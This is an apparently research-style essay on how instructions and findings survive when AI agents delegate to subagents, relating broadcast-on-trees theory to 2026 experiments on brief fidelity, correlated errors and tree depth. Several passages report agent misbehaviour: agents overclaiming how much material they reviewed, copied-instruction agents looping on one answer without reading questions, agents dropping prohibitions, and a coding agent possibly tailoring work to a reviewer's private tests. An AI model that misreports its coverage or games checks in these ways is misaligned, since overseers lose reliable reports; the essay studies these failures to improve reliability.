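In a three-dimensional grid, most nodes have three parents and can take a majority. Makur and colleagues conjecture that recovery is then possible at low noise. They show that this grid is equivalent to a version of Toom's rule, in which each cell of a two-dimensional automaton takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Toom's rule removes any finite island of wrong cells, starting from a corner. If each cell instead takes the majority among itself and all four neighbours, a square island doesn't shrink without noise, as *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) explains.

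The conjecture for three dimensions is unproved, and a related model gives a different answer. *Gaussian Broadcast on Grids* (Jiradilok and Mossel, 2024) replaces bits with real numbers. Each edge adds independent bell-curve noise to the value it carries, and each node averages the values it receives from its parents. In every dimension, the correlation between the root and a weighted sum of a layer's values tends to zero as depth grows, even with the best choice of weights.

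This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a majority vote restores a clean bit whenever most of its inputs are right, while an average passes part of every error on to the next layer. Averaging may still be adequate in a network of limited depth, since it loses information about the root slowly. In two dimensions, if the root's value has the same variance as the noise on one edge, the correlation between the root and the best weighted sum of layer t is about (π/t)^{1/4} when t is large. By the exact formula, the correlation is still 0.39 at layer 100 and 0.13 at layer 10,000.

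## Measuring how faithfully AI agents pass on instructions

To apply the theory to a tree of AI agents, we need to know the fidelity of each handoff, the kinds of error that occur, how often agents make the same mistake, and the shape of the tree. The evidence is best for fidelity and much weaker for shared mistakes, even though shared mistakes can do the most damage.

In an agent tree, the message on a downward edge is a brief, the written instruction one agent gives to a subagent. A brief contains many facts and requirements, so experiments usually measure the share that survives instead of following a single bit. For a yes-or-no requirement, a 5% chance of loss gives an edge fidelity θ of 0.95 if the subagent guesses when the requirement is missing, while a 5% chance of reversal gives 0.90.

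### Copying a brief over several hops

Zeng (2026, *Faithful, Not Corrective*) ran an experiment close to the broadcast model, but with a single chain instead of a tree. A program generated briefs containing twelve made-up facts each, such as a task's owner, a deadline or a forbidden action. The first agent rewrote the whole brief in a set format. Each later agent saw and rewrote only the previous message, for six hops in all. A language model then answered twelve questions from each message, and a program checked its answers against the original facts. Because the facts were made up, the model could not fill gaps from general knowledge.

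With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay and 100 briefs, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in each of five formats. Most of the loss came at the first rewrite. Free prose was the only format that kept losing facts afterwards, and it lost 0.4 percentage points over the six hops. Once the brief is in its format, this model's fidelity per hop is therefore about 0.999 or better. Prose lost no facts when the model was also instructed to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim.

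Zeng also had the agents explain which part of the brief was most urgent before rewriting it. Their messages became 24% to 53% longer, but the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts after six hops, depending on the format. The last column of the table below gives the constant rate per hop that would produce the same fall from the first hop to the sixth.

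| Format (1.5-billion-parameter model, 50 briefs) | Facts kept after 1 hop | After 6 hops | Kept per hop after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with a precision instruction | 96% | 82% | 96.8% |
| JSON with six fixed headings | 80% | 75% | 98.8% |
| Subject–predicate–object lines | 82% | 61% | 94.3% |
| Key–value lines | 77% | 62% | 96.0% |

The small model converted prose into JSON, a structured data format, poorly but then copied the JSON well. After six hops, instructed prose was still more faithful than JSON. If the rates stayed constant, JSON would overtake it at about the tenth hop.

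A single value of θ does not describe this pattern, because the first rewrite is much noisier than the later ones. In a tree, if the root writes one structured brief and sends the same text to every child, every leaf is missing whatever that rewrite lost, as if the root had only one child. If the root writes a separate brief for each child, the losses can differ between children. Zeng suggests having a strong model do the first rewrite and weaker models pass it on, but did not test this.

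The two models differ in family, size and how Zeng ran them, so the comparison does not show how capable a model has to be to relay reliably.

### Why transforming a message loses more

Some relays do far worse. In the first version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) passed 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, along a line of agents. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options.

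The prompts explain much of the collapse. The first agent only analysed the question, and the later agents never saw it. A sensible analysis could still leave out the answer options, and then the later agents had no way to choose between them.

An agent that copies a message has everything it needs in front of it and can check whether the copy is complete, but one that transforms a message has to decide what will matter later, often without knowing how others will use the result. Anything it omits is lost to every later agent. Zeng draws the same distinction and concludes that a relay collapses only if the agents have to transform the content or the model is weak. But the two experiments also used different tasks and scores, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of transformation.

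Ao and colleagues replaced the MMLU experiment in their October 2026 revision, but the new experiments also show the harm from leaving information out. The 228 agents acting as specialists each read one record about an outside service provider and filled in two yes-or-no fields correctly.

In a separate test with eight scheduling problems, a planner that saw only short reports from the specialists made five correct decisions, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases are too few for a precise success rate, but Ao and colleagues calculated that every decision based on the reports alone was the best possible given those reports, so more careful reasoning could not have improved the odds without more information.

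Fidelity therefore depends on what the agents have to do with the message as well as which model they use. A copying test probably overstates how well a tree works when each level has to interpret a goal and break it into subtasks.

### From a complete brief to the right work

An agent can receive a brief with every fact intact and still do the wrong work. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, tried to estimate how often this happens from MAST-Data, a public collection of logs from multi-agent systems with annotated failures. The estimate uses 1,012 logs from five systems whose handoffs could be counted.

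The annotations mark whether agents worked at cross purposes anywhere in a run, but not at which handoff. To get a rate per handoff, He assumed that each brief is understood with probability μ, independently of the others. A run with h handoffs then shows misalignment with probability

1 − (1 − α)μʰ,

where α is a baseline failure rate for the system concerned. The best fit is μ = 0.939, with a 95% interval from 0.935 to 0.960, so about one brief in sixteen goes wrong.

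The evidence for this number is weaker than the sample size suggests. MetaGPT, which contributes 429 of the logs, almost always makes four handoffs. With μ = 0.939, four handoffs would produce misalignment in 22% of runs, but the observed rate is 63%. The fit attributes the difference to MetaGPT's baseline, and it could do the same for almost any value of μ, so these logs barely constrain μ. The estimate depends mostly on the 195 logs from one system, Magentic, where runs with more handoffs clearly fail more often.

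Other reasonable choices change the estimate. It is 0.900 without separate baselines and 0.977 with a narrower definition of misalignment. A broader definition gives 0.944, even though it counts more failures and so should lower the estimate. Runs that go wrong also tend to repeat steps and so log more handoffs, which makes μ look lower than it is. The logs come from benchmark tasks in a collection first published in 2025, and newer models may do better. I would treat 0.94 as a rough figure for older systems and consider anything from 0.90 to 0.98 plausible.

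It is also unclear how to turn μ into an edge fidelity. If a misunderstood brief makes the subagent's answer random, θ equals μ, or 0.94, but if it reverses the answer, θ is 0.88. A subagent that misunderstands part of its brief often still returns something useful.

Both the tree theory and He's formula combine the effects of separate handoffs. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using six multi-agent workflows built from three Qwen models. They ran each workflow with and without a planted error and scored how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these scores to fit a response for each agent, then combined the responses along the workflow to predict the change in the final output. The predicted and measured effects had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 across experimental conditions, compared with 0.47 for a regression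 that predicted the final effect directly.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge a tree by testing its parts. But Yu and colleagues fitted the responses separately for each workflow, so the result doesn't show that measurements from one tree apply to a tree of a different shape.

### What survives on the way back up

He also used 600 logs of AI research agents to measure how much an agent carries forward from what it receives. He checked whether the agent's next turn mentioned each result in a numbered list from a search tool. When the search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it 57% of the time. For lists of 5 to 41 results, it mentioned roughly a third of them.

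The chance that an agent used a given source at any point in a session fell as the number of accumulated sources, b, grew, in proportion to b^(−0.34). An agent that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many.

In Rong He's model, 57% of findings survive each level of summarising. Multiplying this by the 0.939 for briefs gives 0.536, so each extra level loses almost half of the findings. That is probably too pessimistic. The measurement counts it as a loss when an agent ignores an irrelevant search result, as He acknowledges. A subagent has also already selected what to include in its report, so its parent should have less reason to discard parts of it.

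The figure also does not measure the upward fidelity γ from the earlier calculations, which applies to one-bit verdicts. An aggregator might omit half of the supporting details and still pass on the right verdict every time, as the specialists with two yes-or-no fields did.

### Dropped instructions and altered ones

In the theory, a visible loss is much less harmful than a silent one, so we need to know how instructions go missing. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. The researchers ran agents based on GPT-5.4 nano through StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's academic year as 1,284 consecutive tasks. When an agent's context window filled, it handed the remaining work to a new subagent, which later did the same.

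In one design, each agent had to copy its own instructions into the next agent's prompt, and the prompt told it to copy them verbatim. Li and colleagues traced one run in which this failed gradually:

- At the first handover, the agent kept the main instructions, including a rule to look up past lectures before answering exam questions. But it dropped most of the guidance on keeping a searchable record of its work.
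- By the 17th agent in the chain, one line remained of the rule about looking things up. Notes on the current task had replaced the guidance on records, and the agents stopped adding to theirs.
- The 31st agent answered an exam question from general knowledge without searching, and got it wrong. Its guidance still described a task from 270 tasks earlier.

Their own design, JAZ, stores the instructions and the full history as variables, and each agent passes a reference to them instead of retyping the text. Of 207 tasks that depended on information from more than 50 tasks earlier, JAZ passed 72.5% and the copying design passed 38.5%. Lost instructions don't account for the whole gap, because JAZ also records the history automatically, while agents in the copying design had to maintain it themselves.

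Li and colleagues found that agents in nearly every run of the copying design eventually stopped keeping their records. In a second implementation of that design, four of six runs ended up with a loop that submitted the same letter for every remaining task without reading the question, partly because the instruction to solve tasks one at a time had disappeared.

None of these losses was visible to the next agent. A shortened prompt still reads like a complete one, and an agent that has lost a rule still returns a normal-looking answer. Dropped instructions should therefore count as silent losses unless the system checks for them. Requiring a field for each instruction might make some losses visible, because an empty field is easy to detect.

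Dropped instructions also cause more errors in one direction than the other, which a single overall error rate can hide. For example, an agent that loses a prohibition will treat the prohibited action as allowed.

Agents sometimes alter a fact instead of dropping it. In Zeng's test with the small model, 80% of the facts still appeared word for word in the JSON messages after six hops, but the grader answered only 75% of the questions correctly. In at least about 5% of cases, an agent had attached the right words to the wrong thing, such as a name to the wrong role, or the grader had misread the message.

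Zeng also planted errors to see whether later agents would remove them. After the third hop, a program replaced the task owner's name with another plausible name. The wrong name survived three more hops in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the change, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%. The small model copied true and false names about equally well, which is an assumption of the broadcast model. The planted error did not detectably damage the other eleven facts.

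This error was hard to correct because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. An agent might notice an error that contradicts another part of the message, such as a deadline before the start date, but Zeng did not test errors of that kind.

### How often agents make the same mistake

Two agents can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer, and the difference matters when an aggregator takes a vote. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore separates two measures. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. For yes-or-no questions, error agreement is always 100%.

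Joint failure, the share of cases with at least one error in which both agents are wrong, rises with the correlation ρ used earlier. If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time, joint failure is about 5% when their errors are independent and 38% when ρ = 0.5.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations than this for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts. The result was similar after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

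Part of this correlation comes from the questions themselves. If an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which suggests the questions don't explain all of it, but those figures come from other research. Errors on questions with a knowable answer might be less correlated.

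Using models from different developers should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agree more often when both are wrong. More accurate models also agree more on their wrong answers. So replacing a tree's models with more accurate ones may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

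None of these comparisons covers copies of a single model, which many delegation trees use. Copies are probably more alike than different models from the same developer. Li and colleagues' experiment offers a small piece of evidence. All six runs of their copying design gave the same wrong answer to the exam question described above. If each run had picked one of the three wrong options at random, all six would have matched about 0.4% of the time. The answer they gave is true in real mathematics but false under the fictional rules taught in the benchmark's lectures. Once the instruction to look up those rules had disappeared, every copy could answer from the same general knowledge.

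This is only one question, and Li and colleagues picked it because the designs differed on it. But it suggests that independent losses can still produce shared errors. Six chains each lost an instruction separately, then made the same mistake because the copies had the same default. In a tree, that would behave more like an error that spreads across a whole level, which no decoder can correct, than like a flip shared by siblings.

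None of these experiments measures how often siblings misread the same brief in the same way. Someone with a particular tree in mind could test this by sending the same briefs to several copies. If each copy errs on a share ε of the briefs, and two copies err together on a share w, then

ρ = (w − ε²)/(ε(1 − ε)).

Large correlations should show up quickly. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 briefs, two copies would err together about five times if ρ = 0.5, but probably never if their errors were independent. The test should use the briefs the tree will carry, because an ambiguous brief could produce shared errors that a clear one would not.

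### The shape of deployed trees

Most agent trees in everyday use appear to be very small. One analysis of logs from Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, found 7,244 sessions in which the agent used at least one tool. Only 563 of them (7.8%) started a subagent. When an agent delegated, it started one subagent at a time in about three-quarters of cases, and 1.49 on average. No subagent started subagents of its own.

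The average of 1.49 counts only subagents that an agent started together. The data include 2,546 subagent calls, or four or five per delegating session, so the root often has several children by the end. But they usually do different jobs and are not redundant copies.

Delegation also tends to happen early. Doubling the material accumulated in an agent's context slightly lowered the odds of a first delegation, by about 3%. He notes that sessions that run for a long time without delegating may be ones that never would, so this is evidence against a strong response to a filling context, but it does not prove there is no response.

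Some systems prevent deeper trees by design. In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a main agent sends research tasks to subagents that run the same model in fresh contexts and see only their brief. The subagents have no tool for delegating further. Lan and colleagues require each brief to explain why the task matters, what the main agent already knows and what it has ruled out. They report that subagents given only the task tended to search aimlessly or repeat work.

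Experimental systems can pass work on many more times, but often along a line rather than a branching tree. In the logs He used to estimate μ, a typical Magentic run had 17 handoffs and the longest had 41. In Li and colleagues' JAZ runs, the agent that reached the exam question was between 49 and 68 levels deep, because each agent had handed all its remaining work to one successor. If every handoff in such a chain lost 1% of the instructions, about 52% would remain after 65 handoffs, and there would be no sibling agents to supply the rest.

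A single agent can face a similar problem without delegating. When its context fills up, the system may replace it with a summary. In Rong He's production data this happened 4,892 times, and the new context was typically 15% as long as the old one. Much of the lost text may be old tool output that nobody needs. But if the original instructions are summarized too, a long session becomes a relay with one child per node.

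## Judging a hierarchy of AI subagents by the threshold

Suppose an AI agent receives a job with the condition "do not contact customers". It splits the job among subagents, they split their shares further, and the agents in the bottom row do the work. In the broadcast model, the root's bit records whether the job forbids contacting customers. Each brief from an agent to its subagent is an edge, and each agent in the bottom row is a leaf. A flip occurs when a subagent reads its brief and believes the opposite of what its parent believed. The observer sees only what the bottom-row agents did and infers whether the original job included the condition.

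One bit represents one requirement, so a real instruction needs a separate analysis for each requirement that matters. The mapping also treats an agent's behaviour as evidence of what its brief said. That evidence can be weak, because an agent with no reason to write to customers won't write to them, whether or not its brief forbade it.

### Who needs to recover the instruction

The principal, meaning the person or agent that set the job, already knows whether it forbade contacting customers, so it doesn't need to recover that information.

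Recovery matters to people and programs that can't see the original instruction. An auditor might have records of what the working agents did but not of the instructions above them, and an aggregator might have to combine outputs without having seen the job. Recovery also matters if the working agents vote on a yes-or-no question and a misread brief makes an agent answer the opposite question. The vote then comes out right only if the leaves as a group still reflect what the root asked.

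A principal can also use the same formulas to measure the noise from the compliance rate. If 84% of the agents three levels down comply, then (1 + θ³)/2 = 0.84, so the edge fidelity θ is about 0.88.

### The vote and the agents' actions

Suppose each brief silently reverses the condition 6% of the time. Judging from the logs of older agent systems, this is roughly the failure rate, although a misunderstood brief won't always reverse a requirement. Then θ = 0.88 and θ² = 0.77. With two children per node, bθ² is 1.55, and with three it is 2.32, so any tree with a branching factor of 2 or more passes the test.

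The table follows this example in a tree with three children per node.

| Depth | One working agent has the right instruction | Recursive majority identifies the instruction | Every working agent has the right instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 99.0% | 83% |
| 2 | 89% | 98.6% | 48% |
| 3 | 84% | 98.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 64% | 98.5% | almost never |

The last column depends on the number of briefs. A three-level tree has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 briefs, and the chance that all 39 are right is 0.94³⁹, or about 9%. (A second flip occasionally undoes the first, but this adds almost nothing to the chance that every working agent gets the right instruction.) In the other 91% of runs, at least one of the 27 working agents wrongly treats contacting customers as allowed. The average across all runs is about four such agents.

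An auditor would still conclude, almost always correctly, that the job's instructions ruled it out. So recoverability protects the result when the agents vote, since those with the right instruction outvote the rest, but not when each leaf agent acts on its own, because one agent's email reaches the customer even if the other 26 send none.

The contrast doesn't depend on the exact figure of 6%. A single agent three levels down has the right instruction 94% of the time if the error rate is 2% per brief, and 76% of the time if it is 10%. At both rates, every tree with at least two children per node passes the threshold test.

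For all 27 agents to have the right instruction in 95% of runs, no more than about one brief in 760 could fail. Better wording alone may not make the briefs that reliable. Withholding the means of breaking the rule is more dependable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each agent receive no more authority than its parent had. Under this limit, if the top agent cannot email customers, the agents below it cannot gain that power through a misread brief.

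### When errors are not independent

The 98.5% in the table is for agents that misread their briefs independently. Suppose instead that, with probability ½, all the agents on a level share a single random draw, so that they err together or not at all. The earlier ceiling for level-wide errors then limits any auditor to 92% accuracy at depth 3 and 77% at depth 10. A badly worded brief can also make agents err together. If the root sends the same text to all its children, and 6% of such texts reverse the condition, no auditor can be right more than 94% of the time.

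Shared errors don't change the average agent's compliance, but they change how violations are distributed. If the agents at each level always err together, all 27 agents have the right instruction in 84% of runs and the wrong one in the other 16%. With independent errors, only 9% of runs are free of mistakes, but it is very rare for all 27 agents to be wrong. Which is worse depends on the harm. A single leaked password may do as much damage as 27, whereas one unwanted email is much less serious than a mass mailing.

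Letting agents communicate can spread errors as well as correct them. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in one of six copies of grok-4.3. About a third of the agents that received the claim adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five neighbours. More links therefore led to more agents holding the false belief.

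### When losses run in one direction

An agent writing a brief is more likely to leave out a prohibition than to invent one. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of agent roles and a set of facts, and asked which facts each role needed. Averaged over 27 models, the models left out the shared background for 12% to 39% of the roles that did the work, depending on how the roles were connected, and for 17% to 45% of the reviewing roles. They also gave roles information that those roles should not have had, and neither error resembles a symmetric flip.

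An agent that has received a prohibition can also become less likely to obey it as a conversation continues. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tracked how well models followed formatting rules through long debugging conversations. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it always included a required incident number. The gap between prohibitions and requirements was statistically significant in three of the four models with detailed data. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. These were single agents following harmless rules, so the rates may not carry over to delegated work or to prohibitions that matter more. The results still suggest that a compliance test that checks only required actions would miss this kind of failure.

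If a lost prohibition never comes back, an agent at depth n still has it with probability 0.94ⁿ. That is 83% at depth 3 and 54% at depth 10, slightly lower than with symmetric flips. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the same formula for delegation chains. With a 3% loss per step, about 14% of the principal's intent is lost after five steps and 26% after ten.

The auditor's task is easier, however, if briefs can lose the prohibition but never add it by mistake. Finding it in one working agent's instructions then proves that the root had it. With three children per node, at least one copy survives more than 99.9% of the time at any depth. So one-way losses make the instruction easier to recover, even though they make it slightly less likely to reach any particular agent. This applies only to an auditor who can read the agents' instructions, because an agent's behaviour doesn't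 show why it left customers alone.

### When fidelity depends on the message

The tree model gives every edge the same θ, but the reliability of a brief depends on its content. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to look up simple facts on the web, such as the release years of books. In some runs, one agent did all the searching. In others, a main agent had to write a brief for a subagent, which searched and reported back.

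The main agents often added details to the briefs. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what type of work a title was, it got the type right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for books published after its training data ended. When asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it told a subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent gave the song's correct release year, 2015, which did not answer the original question correctly.

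Fidelity measured on familiar material may therefore be far higher than fidelity on unfamiliar material. Such errors are also hard to outvote, because copies of a model may well make the same wrong guess about a new title.

Fidelity can also vary between levels. A low-fidelity level harms a vote most when it is near the root, but its position doesn't affect the average agent's compliance, which depends only on the product of the fidelities along the path from the root to the agent.

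### When the tree is shallow

The threshold is a poor guide to shallow trees, and most deployed trees have only one level of subagents. Calculating the success rate directly is better for these. Many systems also restrict depth. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, describes a setting in OpenAI's Codex CLI that disables the delegation tools for agents at a maximum depth. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents to delegate to copies of themselves, which can delegate in turn, but it sets a depth limit.

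Most of the very deep structures in the evidence are chains, like those in Li and colleagues' experiment. A chain has b = 1, so any noise makes it fail the test.

### When subagents do different work

The most serious objection to the analogy is that agent trees usually lack the broadcast model's redundancy. In that model, a node's children all receive the same bit, so an error in one can be corrected from the others. Rong He argues that subagents usually work on different subtasks, so if one fails, its siblings have no copy of the missing result. Branching then corrects no errors, and each extra level only adds another chance to lose a result.

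He's yield law puts this into numbers. Suppose a task requires N findings, such as facts or test results, which the working agents discover. An agent that summarizes b items keeps each one with probability

r(b) = C b^(−δ),

where C is the chance of keeping a single item and δ measures how quickly crowding reduces that chance. One agent that reads all N findings keeps N · r(N) = C N^(1−δ) of them on average.

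Now arrange the same work in k levels, with b = N^(1/k) items reaching each agent. A finding has to survive k summaries, which happens with probability (C b^(−δ))^k. Since b^k = N, this equals C^k N^(−δ). There are also k − 1 levels of briefs between agents, each understood with probability μ. The expected number of findings that reach the top is therefore

C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ).

The crowding term, N^(1−δ), is the same for every k. Splitting the work gives each agent less to read but passes the findings through more summaries, and these two effects cancel exactly. Each extra level therefore just multiplies the yield by Cμ. Neither C nor μ can exceed 1, so adding a level can never increase the yield.

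With He's estimates (C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34), a hierarchy given a task with 64 findings delivers about 8.9 with one level, 4.8 with two and 2.6 with three. These numbers are probably too low, because the true C is probably higher. Adding levels reduces the number delivered whatever the estimates, but this conclusion depends on the power law. If an agent can summarize up to, say, eight items with almost no loss, then a tree with eight children per node loses little at each level and can beat a single overloaded agent.

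The experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues fit the objection. Their subtasks were independent, which should have suited delegation, but compulsory delegation was less accurate than a single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, topic and time period, and more accurate in 10. For facts newer than the models' training data, a single agent averaged 75% accuracy and compulsory delegation averaged 66%. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and one of them, Qwen, usually did better with compulsory delegation.

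The objection applies to findings passed up the hierarchy, but not to every instruction passed down. "Do not contact customers" applies to all the subtasks, so every branch carries a copy of it, and an auditor could combine evidence from branches that did quite different work. The broadcast model can therefore still describe common rules. But this doesn't help the principal much, because the principal needs every agent to follow the rule.

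### What extra levels can buy

He argues that a hierarchy can still be better than a flat system, because the top agent's context lasts for the whole task and an error that enters it can affect everything afterwards. A flat agent takes in N items, while the top of a k-level tree takes in only N^(1/k). If 2% of items are wrong and N = 100, the top agent avoids every error 13% of the time in a flat system and 82% of the time with two levels. Two levels have a lower yield, but they give the highest product of yield and the chance of avoiding every error. With a million items, the best number of levels is still only four.

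This calculation treats any wrong item as a complete failure, which He admits is too harsh. Cost is a separate argument for depth. A long context is expensive because the agent rereads it at every step, and He estimates that once a task has more than about 400 findings, two levels deliver more findings than one for the same spending. Both arguments favour adding a level only for large tasks, and neither relies on the children correcting each other's errors.

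### When subagents repeat a judgement

Some systems give several agents the same question, such as whether a code change has a security flaw or whether a document meets a standard. Liu and colleagues apply a threshold of this kind to agents that vote in a tree. It is the right sort of test for that case, provided it allows for noisy messages and shared errors.

They suggest that the theory can also cover specialized roles, by treating each child's report as a noisy estimate of the parent's final answer. This seems reasonable if the reports overlap, as when a lawyer and an accountant both judge whether a deal is sound. The approach doesn't work if only one agent has read a crucial file, because averaging the other reports can't recover what that agent missed.

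The b in bθ² should count the agents that answer the same question, not all the children of a node. A parent with six children on six different subtasks has b = 1 for each subtask, so the designer has to add redundancy separately. If 6% of the briefs fail and the agents otherwise make no mistakes, all six results are right 69% of the time. Giving each subtask to three agents and taking a majority raises this to 94%, but uses three times as many agents. If the three agents all succeed or fail together half the time, the figure falls to 81%.

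### Design choices that survive the objections

The evidence strongly supports sending the original text to every level. If each agent reads the principal's own words and misreads them 6% of the time, it has the right instruction 94% of the time at any depth. If each agent instead reads only its parent's version, with the same error rate, that falls to 84% at depth 3 and 64% at depth 10. In Li and colleagues' experiment, passing instructions and history by reference was far more reliable than copying them and cost slightly more ($15.60 per run instead of $13.80). Gamage reports that repeating the rules before they had faded restored compliance, which suggests that agents should also see the text again during long tasks.

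This solution is incomplete because even at 94% per agent, all 27 agents would have the right instruction in only 19% of runs, and an ambiguous original could mislead all of them. Every agent should receive the shared rules in their original form, but other material should go only to the agents that need it. Sun and colleagues warn that an agent writing code could tailor its work to the reviewer's private tests if its brief included them.

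Keeping trees shallow is equally well supported, because arguments with opposite assumptions lead to it. For agents that repeat a judgement, a tree never beats a single aggregator that can read all the reports. In Liu and colleagues' version with numerical scores, extra levels make the result worse once the working agents are more accurate than the level at which a deep tree settles. For agents with different subtasks, a flat system is better under the yield law until cost or errors in the top agent's context become a problem. Compliance also falls with every added brief. A sensible default is one level of subagents, with a second only when the first cannot handle the volume.

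A tree can tolerate far more loss when the observer knows which messages are missing, but asking agents to report their own gaps is less dependable. In an experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, subagents often hit web pages that blocked them, and the main agent didn't find out. After subagents were told to report blocked pages, GPT-5's accuracy with compulsory delegation on questions about economic growth rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% scored by a single GPT-5 agent. The accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, fell from 73% to 64%. With only 30 prompts per test, either change could be due to chance.

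Agents may also make incomplete work look complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 document reviews that required agents to use subagents with 600 that prohibited it. Using subagents led agents to read more of the material, but incomplete reviews were still misleading about how much had been read. It is probably better to check coverage with a program that compares the files an agent opened with the files it was supposed to read.

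The wording of a report also affects how much checking is needed later. Ao and colleagues consider a scheduler that needs outside providers for some appointments. If a report covers only one named provider, a "no" leaves open whether anyone else is free. In 24 test problems, a planned mix of reports, some on named providers and some on whether anyone was free, reduced later record checks to 1.0 per problem, from about 1.5 when every report had the same form. All the final decisions were correct in each design, so the mix saved work but did not improve accuracy.

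There is moderate support for using different models, but only for repeated judgements. Reducing the correlation between three forecasters' errors from 0.77 to 0.5 would make their combined forecast equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasts instead of 1.2. That gain is useful but modest, and a weaker model's extra mistakes could cancel it. For a rule that no agent may break, using different models can do harm. If the error rate stays the same, more independent errors are spread over more runs, so more runs contain at least one violation.

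Sending confidence up the tree along with verdicts has the weakest practical support, although the mathematics behind it is sound. At 6% noise with three children per node, recursive majority is right 98.5% of the time using one-bit messages, and no decoder can exceed 99.0%. Confidence would matter more if noise were near 20% or if messages often failed on the way up.

The confidence would also have to be accurate, and the parent would have to use it well. In tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, one main agent rejected a subagent's correct publication date because the main agent remembered a different one. Main agents also repeated the request after 6% to 9% of correct answers. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that supporting sources might help a main agent decide when to trust a report. A link to a source may be more useful than a stated probability, because the parent can check the source.
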